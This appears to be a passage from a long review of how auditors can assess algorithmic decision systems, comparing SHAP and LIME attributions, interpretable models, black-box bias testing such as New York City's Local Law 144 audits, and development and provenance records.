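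*When Does Shapley-Guided Ensembling Help?* (2026) matches SHAP outputs to the requirements of SR 11-7, the American guidance that regulators replaced in April 2026. It offers an experiment as proof of conceptual soundness. Removing the top group of features lowered the fraud model's AUC by 0.0294. (AUC measures how well a model ranks fraudulent cases above legitimate ones; 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.) The drop shows that the model's performance depended on those features, but it is weak evidence that the designers had good reasons for their choices, which validators also have to assess. The same study found a rank correlation of only 0.49 between two SHAP tools applied to one network, so an auditor would need to know which tool the bank ran.

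### Scoring explanation methods against the AI Act

*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) is the most systematic attempt to connect attribution with the EU's rules. From 30 surveys covering more than 100 explanation algorithms, it selects ten that at least ten of the surveys cited. The ten are SHAP, LIME, two kinds of plot showing how the output changes with a feature (PDP and ICE), four methods based on trees or rules (decision trees, RuleFit, RuleSHAP and Anchors), and two methods that search for contrasting cases (CEM and DiCE). Decision trees count only when fitted afterwards to imitate a black-box model.

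The researchers rated each method from 1 to 5 on seven properties. They also read the Act to identify which properties each provision requires an explanation to have.

| Property | Meaning of a high rating | SHAP | LIME | Annex IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No false positives | Includes only features that influenced the output | 5 | 2 | Required |
| No false negatives | Omits only irrelevant features | 5 | 2 | Required |
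| Completeness | Covers the model's full rationale | 3 | 2 | Required |
| Stability | Similar cases get similar explanations | 4 | 1 | Required |
| Adversarial robustness | Hard to manipulate | 4 | 1 | Required |
| Sparsity | Uses few features | 3 | 3 | Not required |
| Level of detail | Fine-grained | 3 | 2 | Required |

The first three properties make up faithfulness, the next two robustness, and the last two complexity. The overall score of a method for a provision is

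S = (1/n) Σ [ Σ λs / Σ λ ]

Here n is the number of categories that the provision requires, and the outer sum runs over those categories. The inner sums run over the required properties within a category, s is the rating divided by 5, and λ is a legal weight: 1 for a mandatory property, 0.75 for a preferable one and 0.5 for a partial requirement. Every property that Annex IV requires is mandatory, so SHAP's score comes from plain averages:

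- Robustness is (0.8 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.80.
- Faithfulness is (1 + 1 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.87.
- Complexity consists only of level of detail, which is 0.60.
- The mean of the three is 0.76.

SHAP also scores 0.84 for Articles 13 and 14, which cover information for deployers and human oversight, and 0.80 for Article 86, the right to an explanation. It ranks first for all three. For Annex IV, RuleSHAP follows with 0.73 and PDP with 0.70. LIME has no Annex IV score because that provision concerns documentation of the whole system, and the researchers excluded methods that explain only single cases. SHAP qualified because an analyst can combine its explanations of many cases into a general summary.

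Sovrano and colleagues asked ChatGPT for initial ratings, reviewed them against the literature and settled disagreements by rereading the papers. They changed every rating the chatbot had proposed, so the final ratings represent their own judgement. They describe the ratings as meaningful only relative to the other methods in the set. The two fives for SHAP assume that its values are computed exactly, not estimated from a sample. The rankings held when they changed the legal weights by up to 0.2, but this check did not test the ratings themselves.

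The 0.76 score measures the quality of SHAP explanations on the properties the researchers think Annex IV requires of an explanation. It does not mean that SHAP covers 76% of Annex IV, though the researchers somewhat encourage that reading by describing the score as interpretable as "a percentage of regulatory alignment". The formula's only inputs are a method and a provision, so it ignores training data, test reports and the history of changes. The lender would get 0.76 whether it had documented every removed application or thrown all its records away.

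Even as a rating of quality, SHAP's score of 0.76 is a little high because the scale starts at 1. A method that showed none of the required properties would still score 0.20. If a rating of 1 counted as zero, SHAP would score 0.69.

Sovrano and colleagues write that the scores are not proof of legal compliance, and that providers must combine explanations with data governance, human oversight and documentation. They advise providers to use SHAP or RuleSHAP as the main evidence for managing risk and monitoring performance, then condense the results into simple rules or trees for the technical file. For a provider that has already decided to use a post-hoc method, the study gives reasonable grounds for preferring SHAP to LIME.

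### Explanations as corroboration

A more modest position is that auditors should accept explanations only alongside other evidence. Insurance supervisors have taken roughly this line. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper, summarises guidance from the supervisors' international association. Under this guidance, an insurer could be allowed to deploy a complex system if it also deploys tools such as Shapley values or LIME, with their limitations recognised. Where the risks are high or the tools fall short, the insurer could consider a simpler model. The guidance also notes that auditors and supervisors need more technical information than policyholders do.

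*Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025) develops the idea in more detail for hospitals. Its framework is one independent researcher's proposal and has no official standing in the NHS, the UK's public health service. Existing NHS safety standards require a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong and what staff have done about it, and a safety case, which sets out the argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Gigiu would add explanations to these documents at five checkpoints: hazard identification, validation, clinical evaluation, risk control and monitoring after release.

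Gigiu illustrates this with a simulated warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Combined SHAP scores showed that the model gave too much weight to age and white blood cell count and too little to lactate and breathing rate, so it might miss patients with unusual symptoms. The developers logged this as a hazard, added data and retrained the model. New SHAP scores then showed a better balance, and LIME explanations of individual predictions matched what doctors would expect. These results went into the safety case.

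This works well for finding the hazard, but it is weaker evidence that the developers fixed it, because a model can weight the features sensibly and still miss the same patients. Only a test on patients with unusual symptoms would show whether the fix worked. Gigiu allows for this by calling explanations "corroborative rather than conclusive" and asking for performance, bias and safety tests as well, although the same passage also describes explanations as core safety evidence. Nobody has yet tried the framework in a working hospital.

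Suppose the lender's file states that the engineers expected higher debt to lower the credit score, and that they confirmed this before launch. The auditor reruns SHAP on several hundred applications and finds negative SHAP scores for debt wherever it is well above the average in the background dataset. This supports the first statement with evidence the lender didn't control. It doesn't show whether the engineers checked before launch, because the model would behave the same way if they hadn't. Positive SHAP scores for debt among heavily indebted applicants would be more useful, because they would contradict the file and give the auditor good reason to doubt the rest of it.

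One of Gigiu's smaller recommendations, which would help any auditor, is that developers keep explanations under version control and link each one to a digital fingerprint of the model or data behind it. With that link, the lender could show that its analyst had explained the model that refused the applicant, not a later one.

### Stating the limits and measuring the gaps

Other researchers accept that explanations mislead people and want to fix how providers present them. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the provider attach a card stating what a reader may conclude. The sample loan card, based on a decision tree trained on German credit data, tells a refused applicant to open a savings account and deposit 100 marks. It says the advice holds for any larger amount, as long as the applicant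 doesn't open a checking account. It also says that a change of job or in the number of dependants might alter the result. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual with no stable region around it, or around the original applicant, gives no reliable information about the model's behaviour.

The version for SHAP is more technical. SHAP scores are locally stable if, for every person x in a region around the applicant x₀ and every feature j,

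|φⱼ(x) − φⱼ(x₀)| ≤ εⱼ

where εⱼ is a tolerance that the provider states. Since the scores add up to the output, the output can vary within the region by no more than the sum of the tolerances. If the lender's card gave a tolerance of 0.02 for each of its two features, everyone in the region would score between 0.34 and 0.42. All of them would fall below the 0.45 cutoff, and an auditor could test this by submitting applications from the region.

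Stable scores can still mislead. In one heart disease model, the SHAP scores for age rise from younger to older patients, but the predicted risk for one patient falls as the researchers increase the age and hold everything else fixed. The other features' scores also change with age, which a plot of the age scores alone does not show. The proposed card therefore shows the largest and smallest changes in prediction from varying age for similar patients. If the two are far apart, the reader should not use the plot to predict the effect of changing age.

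Günther and colleagues acknowledge that a card can't fix every explanation. They have not yet tested whether cards reduce misreadings, and each method and use needs its own card design. Cards appeal to auditors because they turn a vague picture into claims that can be false and make the provider responsible for those claims.

A card covers one explanation, but an auditor usually wants to know about all of a system's decisions. In *TRACE*, Pathak (2026) proposes measuring the share of decisions that a firm cannot explain to a set standard. Each week the firm samples 500 decisions and rates the explanations for each. Half the rating depends on how much of the prediction the top eight SHAP features cover, 30% on whether SHAP and LIME rank the features alike, and 20% on whether similar decisions get similar explanations over time. A decision fails if its best explanation rates below 0.75.

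Pathak reports a year's results from one fraud detection system that handled 50,000 transactions a day. Its accuracy stayed at about 98%, but the share of decisions whose explanations failed rose from 11% at launch to 23% on the day of an audit. For transactions above $10,000, the share was 62%. An average for the whole system would have hidden how poor the explanations were for the largest sums.

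Pathak's figures do not support the claim to have predicted the failure six months ahead. The reported growth of 0.008 a week would have added about 0.41 over the year, but the published figures rise by 0.12. The final figure of 0.23 is below the 0.25 limit that was supposed to define a breach. Pathak also dates the enforcement of Article 13 to August 2026, although the EU had postponed it. The measurement is more useful than the forecast. A lender that kept such a series would hold dated records for a sample of all its decisions, which an auditor should prefer to a few explanations that the lender picked. However, the rating depends heavily on agreement and consistency, and two methods can agree on a wrong explanation.

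### Attribution through a chain of models

Critics of attribution often object that it covers one model, while real decisions depend on several. A bank's model may use a credit score from one company and a fraud score from another. Applying SHAP to the bank's model alone would show that the credit score mattered, but the applicant would learn very little from that.

Chen and colleagues answered this objection in 2022 with a method for passing Shapley values back through a chain of models. The bank first divides its model's output among the inputs, including the credit score. It then sends the credit company the amount assigned to that score, and the company divides it among the data used to calculate the score. The companies can keep their models secret from each other, but they have to cooperate and use the same comparison cases.

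To apply this to the lender, suppose that the applicant's debt figure is itself an estimate by a credit bureau's model, based on card balances and a car loan. For simplicity, the background dataset contains one other person. The bureau's estimate is £8,000 higher for the applicant than for that person, with £6,000 of the difference due to card balances and £2,000 due to the car loan. The lender's model gave debt a score of −0.16. The method splits this in the same proportions:

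- Card balances get −0.16 × 6,000 / 8,000 = −0.12.
- The car loan gets −0.16 × 2,000 / 8,000 = −0.04.

When there are several comparison cases, the method repeats the calculation for each and averages the results. Chen and colleagues tried it on a simulated chain built from data on home equity loans. The bank model's explanation showed only that the fraud and credit scores were very important. Passing the values back showed that the fraud score relied heavily on the age of the applicant's oldest account, and the credit score on how recently the applicant had fallen behind on payments. In tests that removed the top-ranked features, the method performed about as well as the best general-purpose methods. It also took far less time to compute.

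The method is fast, but it only approximates the true Shapley values and doesn't guarantee all the mathematical properties that supporters of SHAP rely on. For high-stakes decisions, Chen and colleagues suggest that running an exact method in full or using an interpretable model may be more appropriate, but neither is feasible when separate companies own the models and won't share them.

An auditor can now trace the refusal back through the lender's model and the bureau's model to a card balance, so the objection that attribution stops at one model is out of date. The lender could also add the 0.45 cutoff as the last step in the chain and attribute the refusal instead of the score.

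However, the chain includes only computations that run on the applicant's data. Before training, the lender's staff discarded applications from everyone who had moved house within the year. This applicant's income and debt never passed through that step, so no part of the −0.16 can be assigned to it. Discarding those applications may well have changed the model, and therefore the score of 0.38. To find out, the auditor would have to recover the applications and retrain the model with them.

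## The case for interpretable models or direct testing instead

Supporters of attribution mostly assume that whoever runs the tool wants to know what the model does. That is doubtful when a lender explains why it refused a loan, because the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the decision. Some critics conclude that organisations should make important decisions only with models simple enough for people to understand. Others want auditors to ignore the explanations and test the decisions. Both groups examine the finished system and object to post-hoc explanation.

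### The lender's interest in its own explanation

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) sets out that objection in full, starting with the interests of the people involved. SHAP can help engineers debug their own model because they share a goal and gain nothing by fooling themselves. But when a refused applicant suspects a bank of discrimination, the two have opposing interests. The bank has to provide the explanation, and it benefits if the explanation gives the applicant nothing to contest.

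Lawmakers and philosophers hope that explanations will build trust, let people challenge decisions and help them do better next time. All of this requires the explanations to be true. Someone who repeatedly gives reasons to the same audience has an incentive to be truthful, because lying would damage that audience's trust later. This incentive may be missing when the audience is a refused applicant, who may ask only once.

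According to Bordt and colleagues, a complicated model generally has no single true reason for an output that a law could demand, because there is no mathematically unique way to divide the result among the features. The uniqueness of the Shapley value doesn't solve this, because somebody still has to choose the background dataset.

The provider of the explanation therefore gets to choose. Bordt and colleagues ran small experiments to see how much the choices matter.

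| What the provider chooses | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation method | Four methods applied to one person's prediction from one income model | The methods disagreed about which features mattered most |
| One explanation out of many | Counterfactuals for people in a German credit dataset with 20 features | More than 100 for each person |
| The model | Linear regression and a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) trained on the same diabetes data, with 94% of predictions in agreement | SHAP scores differed even where the predictions agreed |
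| The comparison data | SHAP for one case in an artificial dataset, against its own group and then against everyone | Almost all the credit moved from one feature to the other |

The lender could change the SHAP scores considerably just by choosing different comparison data. Suppose its analyst compares the applicant only with people who owe the same amount, a defensible choice because their finances are similar, and that these people's incomes are spread like those in the original sample. Their average score is then 0.35, which is what the model gave earlier when only debt was known. Adding the applicant's income raises the score to 0.38, while adding their debt changes nothing because everyone in the comparison has the same debt. The SHAP scores are therefore +0.03 for income and 0 for debt. The applicant would be told that neither feature had counted against them, although they would have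 got the loan with £3,000 less debt.

The analyst calculated both sets of scores correctly, so an auditor could not call either one false. Bordt and colleagues accept that a code review might expose crude manipulation. It is much harder to argue that a lender with an accurate model should have trained a different model or picked a different background.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that the explanations are useless to an auditor who can send the model inputs. The auditor needs this access even to check that the explanations have something to do with the model. But with it, the auditor can also measure directly whether the model treats groups differently, using a dataset the lender did not choose.

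Bordt and colleagues' argument is a strong objection to relying on an attribution report that the lender hands over, but a much weaker one to attributions that the auditor computes. When an auditor runs SHAP on a vendor's forty-field model to find out whether it uses marital status, the auditor is testing the model. Bordt and colleagues partly concede this, saying that an examiner's tests may resemble explanation algorithms and that what matters is who designs and runs them.

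### Neutral plots in motor insurance

This argument applies even if the lender is honest. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2024) examines what a dishonest company could do in insurance, where regulators already ask for interpretation outputs. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners expects insurers that use tree-based models in their rate filings to provide plots of how each input relates to the prediction, along with a rational explanation for what the plots show.

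One common choice is the partial dependence plot. To draw one for driver's age, an analyst sets every customer's age to 20, averages the model's predictions, and repeats this for other ages. A flat line suggests that age makes no difference on average.

Xin and colleagues trained a model to predict the number of claims from 14 features, using 99,918 French motor insurance records from a 2017 pricing competition. They then altered the model to flatten the plots for driver's age and vehicle value while changing as few predictions as possible. They split the records into five parts, repeatedly building the altered model on four and checking it on the fifth. The plots for the held-out records were nearly flat, and the altered model kept most of the original predictions. Flattening the plots further generally changed more predictions.

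Results were similar for age and race in a dataset of about 5,800 people screened in Florida's criminal justice system. In simulated data, where the features were weakly correlated, the altered model kept 92.09% of the original predictions on average.

In an article for the Wharton School, Huang and Hooker use the term "interpretability arbitrage" for when a company satisfies its board and regulator with interpretation outputs but leaves its decisions unchanged. They advise companies to examine the model's actual outputs for groups of real customers, for example by age band or location, and to treat interpretation plots as signals that need checking.

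Researchers have built models that make discriminatory decisions while their LIME and SHAP explanations look harmless.

The insurance study shows that this is possible, not that any insurer has done it. It also assumes that the regulator can't inspect the code. As a partial defence, Xin and colleagues suggest plotting a separate curve for every customer alongside the average. In their criminal justice example, the individual curves revealed anomalies that the average had hidden, though only when they plotted all of them. Still, an auditor who receives a flat plot from an insurer learns very little about whether older drivers pay more because of their age.

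### Models that people can read

When a model is interpretable enough to be its own explanation, the lender has no separate explanation to choose. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for such models in a 2019 paper, which argues that people should use them for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black-box models. According to Xin and colleagues, she objects that post-hoc explanations can never be fully faithful to the original model. An explanation that matched the model on every input could replace it, but any other explanation is wrong about some applicants, and a refused applicant can't tell whether they are one of them. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, also attributes to Rudin the complaints that these explanations are unstable and come with no formal guarantee of accountability.

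The lender could replace its model with a short rule list:

1. Refuse if debt is more than half of annual income.
2. Otherwise, refuse if income is below £15,000.
3. Otherwise, grant the loan.

Suppose the applicant earns £20,000 and owes £13,000. The first rule refuses them, and they can see that owing £3,000 less would have got them the loan. Nobody has to pick a background dataset, and the auditor, the lender and the applicant all get the same explanation.

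The lender could still choose the rule list that looks best from several that might predict repayment about equally well. But it would then have to lend by those rules. Unlike changing a background dataset, which costs the lender nothing, choosing a bad rule list would cost it money in defaults. Bordt and colleagues expected interpretable models to be harder to manipulate when the party giving an explanation and its audience have opposing interests, although in 2022 they knew of no research that had tested this.

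### The dispute over lost accuracy

Companies usually defend complex models by saying that they predict better. Those who share Rudin's view reply that the gain is often small or absent. Xin and colleagues note that in certain contexts generalised additive models, which add up one separate curve per feature, predict about as accurately as black-box models. Two experiments that Bordt and colleagues ran for another purpose also support this reply. Linear regression performed comparably to a random forest on the diabetes data, and the two had similarly low error on breast cancer data. These are small benchmark datasets, so the results are little evidence of how much accuracy a bank with millions of records would lose by using a simpler model.

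Xin and colleagues would reserve black-box models with interpretation tools for cases where accuracy is critical and the need for interpretation is fairly low. An auditor could apply this advice by asking the lender to train a readable model on the same data and report the difference in accuracy. If the difference were half a percentage point, the lender would have trouble justifying its black box. The auditor should examine the readable model too, since a lender that wanted to keep its existing system might not try hard to build a good alternative.

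Organisations often can't compare a language model with an interpretable one. Leonelli argues that Rudin was writing when organisations could still choose between an interpretable model and a black box, and that in many fields they no longer have that choice: "One cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree." For example, a rule list can't read letters from people claiming benefits, so a public agency that uses a language model for this has no interpretable alternative whose accuracy it could measure.

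Leonelli proposes keeping the language model but not letting it make the decision. Experts would first draw up a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables such as employment status, income and residency, linked by probabilities. The language model would read the letter and propose a value for each variable. The network would check whether the values were consistent and, if they weren't, have the language model reread the letter. The network would then calculate the probability that the person is eligible. A claimant could challenge a particular variable or connection.

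This is only a design so far. Leonelli says its most uncertain part is the translation of free text into the network's variables, and that part should also worry an auditor most. If the language model misread a letter and recorded a working person as unemployed, the network's reasoning would be transparent but based on a false input. The consistency check would catch the mistake only if the false record contradicted something else in the letter.

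Rudin's argument is therefore strong for the lender, whose model takes a few numbers from a form, and weaker for systems that work with language. Even for the lender, a readable model doesn't show the auditor how it was built. The rule that debt must not exceed half of income would look the same whether or not staff had dropped applications before training. Cen and Alur (2024) say in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that, in general, an auditor can't learn about the developers' process and reasoning from a trained model alone. They add that this matters legally because blame depends partly on intent in much of American law.

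### Testing what the system does

Cen and Alur nevertheless think that access to the trained model should come first, because only the trained model makes the decisions. Access to the training data, the training procedure, or the model's design without its learned values is not enough to determine how the system behaves. Developers can produce many different models from the same data, procedure or design, and those models may differ in accuracy and fairness. Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access, the weakest form of access to the trained model.

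Direct testing gives auditors concrete evidence about a particular system. If an auditor submits two applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and the scores differ, the system's scoring depends on sex in at least that case.

The auditor can also test the model before the lender launches it, or on situations that haven't arisen yet. For example, the auditor might simulate a recession by cutting every income in a set of applications by a fifth, then count how many more people the lender would refuse.

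The same tests work for any model that accepts the same inputs. If the lender replaced its model with a neural network, the auditor could resend the same applications and compare the results. A regulator could use one set of tests for every lender in the country without asking for source code, which companies guard as a trade secret.

Cen and Alur also compare models with people. To test a company's recruiters this way, an auditor would have to give them all the same applications and hope they judged each one as they normally would. Recruiters who knew about the audit could hide their real preferences. A model can score the same ten thousand applications as often as the auditor likes, and Cen and Alur write that the results are guaranteed to be faithful to its behaviour in practice. This holds only if the lender gives the auditor access to the version it uses for customers.

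Cen and Alur propose treating an audit as a statistical hypothesis test. The auditor begins with a presumption, for instance that the system selects two groups at the same rate, and decides in advance how much evidence would overturn it. The presumption determines who carries the burden of proof, as in a court, and the evidence threshold sets how often the auditor will accuse an innocent company.

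### New York City's bias audits

New York City has required tests of this general kind since July 2023. Under *Local Law 144 of 2021*, an employer may screen candidates with an automated tool only if an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the audit. The employer must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes the law as the first in the world to require companies to conduct and publish such audits of commercial products. It calls them "disparate impact" audits instead, because they measure only one type of bias and only by race and gender.

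The auditor calculates a selection rate for each group, which is the share of its applicants that the tool moves forward. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. Suppose a tool screens 1,000 men and 1,000 women:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,000 | 300 | 30% | 0.30 / 0.30 = 1.00 |
| Women | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 0.20 / 0.30 = 0.67 |

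The tool selects women at two-thirds the rate of men. If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor repeats the calculation for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. The auditor does not need to explain any individual score to do this.

The ratio doesn't show how much evidence supports it. If the true rates were equal, a gap this large among 2,000 applicants would arise by chance less than one time in a million. If the tool selected 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, the ratio would still be 0.67, but a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Cen and Alur point out that the city's rules call for enough data to be statistically significant but don't specify how an auditor should judge that.

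Small groups make this worse. In the city's worked example, the lowest ratio is 0.79, for Native American women, but there are only 17 of them and the tool selected seven. One more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The auditor could also have left this group out, because the rules let auditors exclude any category that makes up less than 2% of the data.

The law gives auditors less access than Cen and Alur's minimum. In the city's example, the vendor gives the auditor historical data about past selections, and the auditor may calculate every ratio without submitting an application to the tool. Auditors may use other test data only when there isn't enough historical data. The audit is therefore only as reliable as the data the company supplies, and according to Cen and Alur, the rules even allow the company to leave out particular periods if it says so.

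The law also sets no minimum ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.67 has complied and may keep using the tool, although a rejected candidate may still sue under other laws.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's review of the city agency responsible covered July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's complaints line, and 75% of the calls never reached the agency. The agency had reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32.

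The agency had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office about possible violations. It agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. In a November note, *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects the agency's enforcement in general to become more aggressive.

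Few companies have published audits. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected all the bias audits they could find up to early November 2024, which came to 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. One reason may be that companies largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, as Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement, which under the city's rules means that its output is the only factor, outweighs every other factor, or overrules other conclusions. An employer that describes a tool's score as one consideration among several can conclude that it needs no audit.

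Most of these failures concern who has to run the test and who checks it. The calculation is simple enough that an outsider with the data can repeat it in minutes. This is an advantage over SHAP scores, which two competent analysts can calculate differently.

### What tests can miss

Casper and colleagues object to relying on black-box tests even when auditors run them properly. A system can receive far more inputs than anyone could try, so testers have to guess which ones matter and can miss rare failures, including backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only a particular input sets off. If a credit model makes an absurd decision on one application in 10,000, an auditor who submits 1,000 random applications has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

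This objection is stronger for larger systems. The lender's model takes only income and debt, so an auditor could try each of 200 incomes with each of 100 levels of debt and cover practically every realistic case in 20,000 queries. A model with forty fields and ten possible values for each has 10⁴⁰ combinations. Casper and colleagues mainly had large general-purpose models in mind, and those accept any text.

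Results also depend on which inputs the auditor chooses. If all the invented applicants have steady salaries, the auditor will learn nothing about how the model treats people with irregular earnings. Casper and colleagues warn that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination even though its underlying reasoning is biased. A developer that knows the test cases in advance can also adjust the system's answers to them without fixing the fault. Auditors should keep their test cases secret until they run them, and change them from one audit to the next.

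Black-box access also prevents an auditor from examining components separately. Suppose the lender had put a filter in front of its model to reject anyone who had been in their job for less than six months. The auditor would see refusals but couldn't tell whether they came from the filter or the model. The lender would need this information to fix the problem, and the auditor would need it to find out who had approved the rule.

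Accuracy is harder to test than differences in treatment. An auditor can invent applicants and compare their scores, but invented applicants never repay or default, so the auditor can't check whether the model was right about them. The auditor needs records of real past borrowers to check accuracy, and the lender may have trained the model on the same people.

If an auditor's test data overlaps with the model's training data, the test result may be worthless. Suppose the model is right about 80% of new applicants but has effectively memorised the people in its training data. If half of the test cases were also in the training data, the measured accuracy would be 90%. If all of them were, it would be 100%, and the auditor would have learned nothing about how the model treats new applicants.

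A high score doesn't show which of these situations applies, so the auditor needs the lender's development records to compare the test cases with the training data. The auditor could instead test the model only on loans made after training ended, but would still need a reliable record of that date.

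## The case for examining how the system was built

An auditor who suspects that test cases leaked into the training data needs the lender's development records to find out whether they did. Some researchers go further and argue that auditors should examine how a system was built and run even if the model passes every test.

### Reviewing the process behind a decision

*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) borrows its approach from administrative law, which governs decisions by public bodies. English courts have long reviewed these decisions by examining how they were made. Judges generally ask whether the official considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, had the facts right, and avoided even the appearance of bias, rather than whether the outcome was right. Officials have no general duty to give reasons.

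A reviewer could examine the lender in the same way without understanding how the model works. The reviewer would look at which features the designers chose, which past applications they trained the model on, what data the lender entered for this applicant, and how far any employee relied on the score. Cobbe and colleagues propose that private companies keep the records such a review would need, though they don't propose holding those companies to public-law standards.

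An examination of how a system was built can start with the decision to commission it. Before a lender collects any data for a credit model, someone has decided to automate credit decisions and to predict defaults rather than late payments or profit. SHAP values are calculated after these choices and don't explain them. Board minutes, consultants' reports and impact assessments may show who made the choices and why.

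The records have to exist before anyone can review them. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) argue in *Accountable Algorithms* that designers must plan for oversight from the start, because the tools they can use while building a system are far more powerful than any they can add later. Publishing the source code afterwards would not be enough, since the code of a machine learning system shows how it learns but not the rule it learned from the data. Even a person who knows the rule may wonder whether the organisation applied it in their case.

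Kroll and colleagues want organisations to be able to prove procedural regularity, meaning that they applied announced rules consistently. They accept that a consistently applied rule can still be a bad one. The lender meets this standard if it refuses everyone who scores below 0.45, even if a careless contractor labelled the training data. An auditor would have to examine the labelling as well.

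Several organisations may contribute to one decision. Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018) propose *Decision Provenance*, which means recording the data and actions that lead to a decision, as well as its effects. They compare it to tracing goods through a supply chain. If a credit bureau had supplied a wrong debt figure for the applicant, such records would show where the error began and which other decisions it affected. They could also show that the lender's engineers were not to blame.

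How the model was built matters even if it seems to treat people well. The lender can't observe whether the people it refused would have repaid, so evidence of careful work gives some reason to trust the model where no test can check it. Some requirements also apply regardless of how the model behaves, such as having the right to use the data.

### What an auditor can do with the records

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests alone are not enough. They find that outside-the-box access helps auditors design tests, notice possible problems and trace known problems to their source.

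Examining how a system was built improves an auditor's tests mainly by showing what the developer has already done. If a lender's engineers compared refusal rates for men and women but never looked at people with irregular earnings, the auditor can concentrate on irregular earnings. The developer's code and settings also save time. Auditors of large models sometimes train a model further to see whether harmful abilities emerge, and Casper and colleagues note that this can require settings that took weeks or months of testing to find.

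Records can also reveal shortcuts. Casper and colleagues give the example of a system that may have learned the biases of an unrepresentative group of people because it was trained on their data. At the lender, the auditor might find a line in the cleaning script that replaces every missing income with the average, and would then check how accurate the model is for borrowers who left their income blank.

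Tracing starts from a known fault. Suppose the auditor finds that the model is much less accurate for self-employed borrowers, and the filtering script shows that staff dropped every application without a payslip. The auditor can ask the lender to restore those applications, retrain the model and repeat the test. If accuracy improves, the auditor has found a cause that the lender can fix. Without the script, the auditor could report the fault but would have to guess the cause.

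Casper and colleagues also expect developers to take fewer risks if they know an auditor will read about their decisions. This prediction is plausible, but the effect has not been measured.

### Seven kinds of construction evidence

The lender's auditor would need several kinds of records. Annex IV of the EU AI Act covers many of them in general terms, but an auditor would ask more specific questions.

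| Kind of evidence | What the auditor would ask | Why attribution can't answer | Record that could answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data origin and rights | Where did the applications come from, and could the lender use them for this purpose? | Lawful and unlawful data can produce the same model | Source list, contracts, conditions of collection |
| Selection, cleaning and labelling | What did staff remove or change, and who decided what counts as a default? | Removed applications are not inputs to the finished model | Filtering script, labelling instructions, names and dates |
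| Training code, settings and versions | Could someone else rebuild this model? | SHAP starts from the finished model | Code version, settings, log of the training run |
| Third-party components | What did the lender buy, and how did it check the supplier? | A score for a bought-in figure doesn't show how the supplier produced it | Contract, supplier's documentation, acceptance tests |
| All tests | Which tests did the model fail? | Scores contain no test history | Complete log of tests, with dates |
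| Design choices and approvals | Who chose 0.45, and what else did they consider? | The lender applies the cutoff after the model produces a score | Minutes, signed approvals, reasons |
| Deployment and later changes | Which version and settings were in use that day? | SHAP explains whichever version the analyst loads | Release log, decision log, history of settings |

The origin of data matters partly because data can come with conditions on its use. The GDPR lets companies use personal data only in ways compatible with the purpose it was collected for. Singh and colleagues point out that a company that obtains data from a third party will struggle to comply if it doesn't know those conditions. A single training set may combine material from data brokers, sensors, staff and other models, each with its own restrictions.

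Reading the data can also reveal problems that nobody was looking for. Casper and colleagues cite audits by Birhane and colleagues and by Thiel, who found hateful, sexual and child-abuse-related content in widely used training datasets. Other users had overlooked it. Attribution for a model trained on one of these datasets would score the words or pixels of a particular input, and would not direct anyone to the abusive material. Outsiders could conduct these audits because the datasets were public. Auditing a company's private data requires special access.

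In *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (2026), Vonderhaar, Couder and colleagues recommend that developers record the criteria for including data, every cleaning step, the labels and the choice of features, along with the person responsible and the date. Popular tracking tools store dataset versions and training settings, but Vonderhaar and colleagues note that they aren't built to handle cleaning steps or feature choices. A lender using one of these tools could therefore be unable to tell its auditor why some applications are missing from the dataset.

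Vonderhaar and colleagues also tested whether someone could rebuild a model from its records. They saved the data, cleaning steps and final formula for a simple linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. Then they followed the records in Excel, removing the empty entries, rescaling the input and fitting the line, and got the same formula. A simple linear regression is about the easiest model to rebuild. To rebuild a neural network, an auditor would also need the versions of the code and software libraries and the starting point for any random choices, and the result might still differ slightly.

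When a system includes components from other companies, the lender may be unable to obtain some of the records. In an Australian case cited by Cobbe and colleagues, an applicant could not find out how an automated system calculated rental subsidies, because the system belonged to a third party and was protected by intellectual property rights. Cobbe and colleagues recommend arrangements that allow customers to audit suppliers or compel them to provide information. The lender should negotiate these terms before it signs the contract, while it can still choose another supplier.

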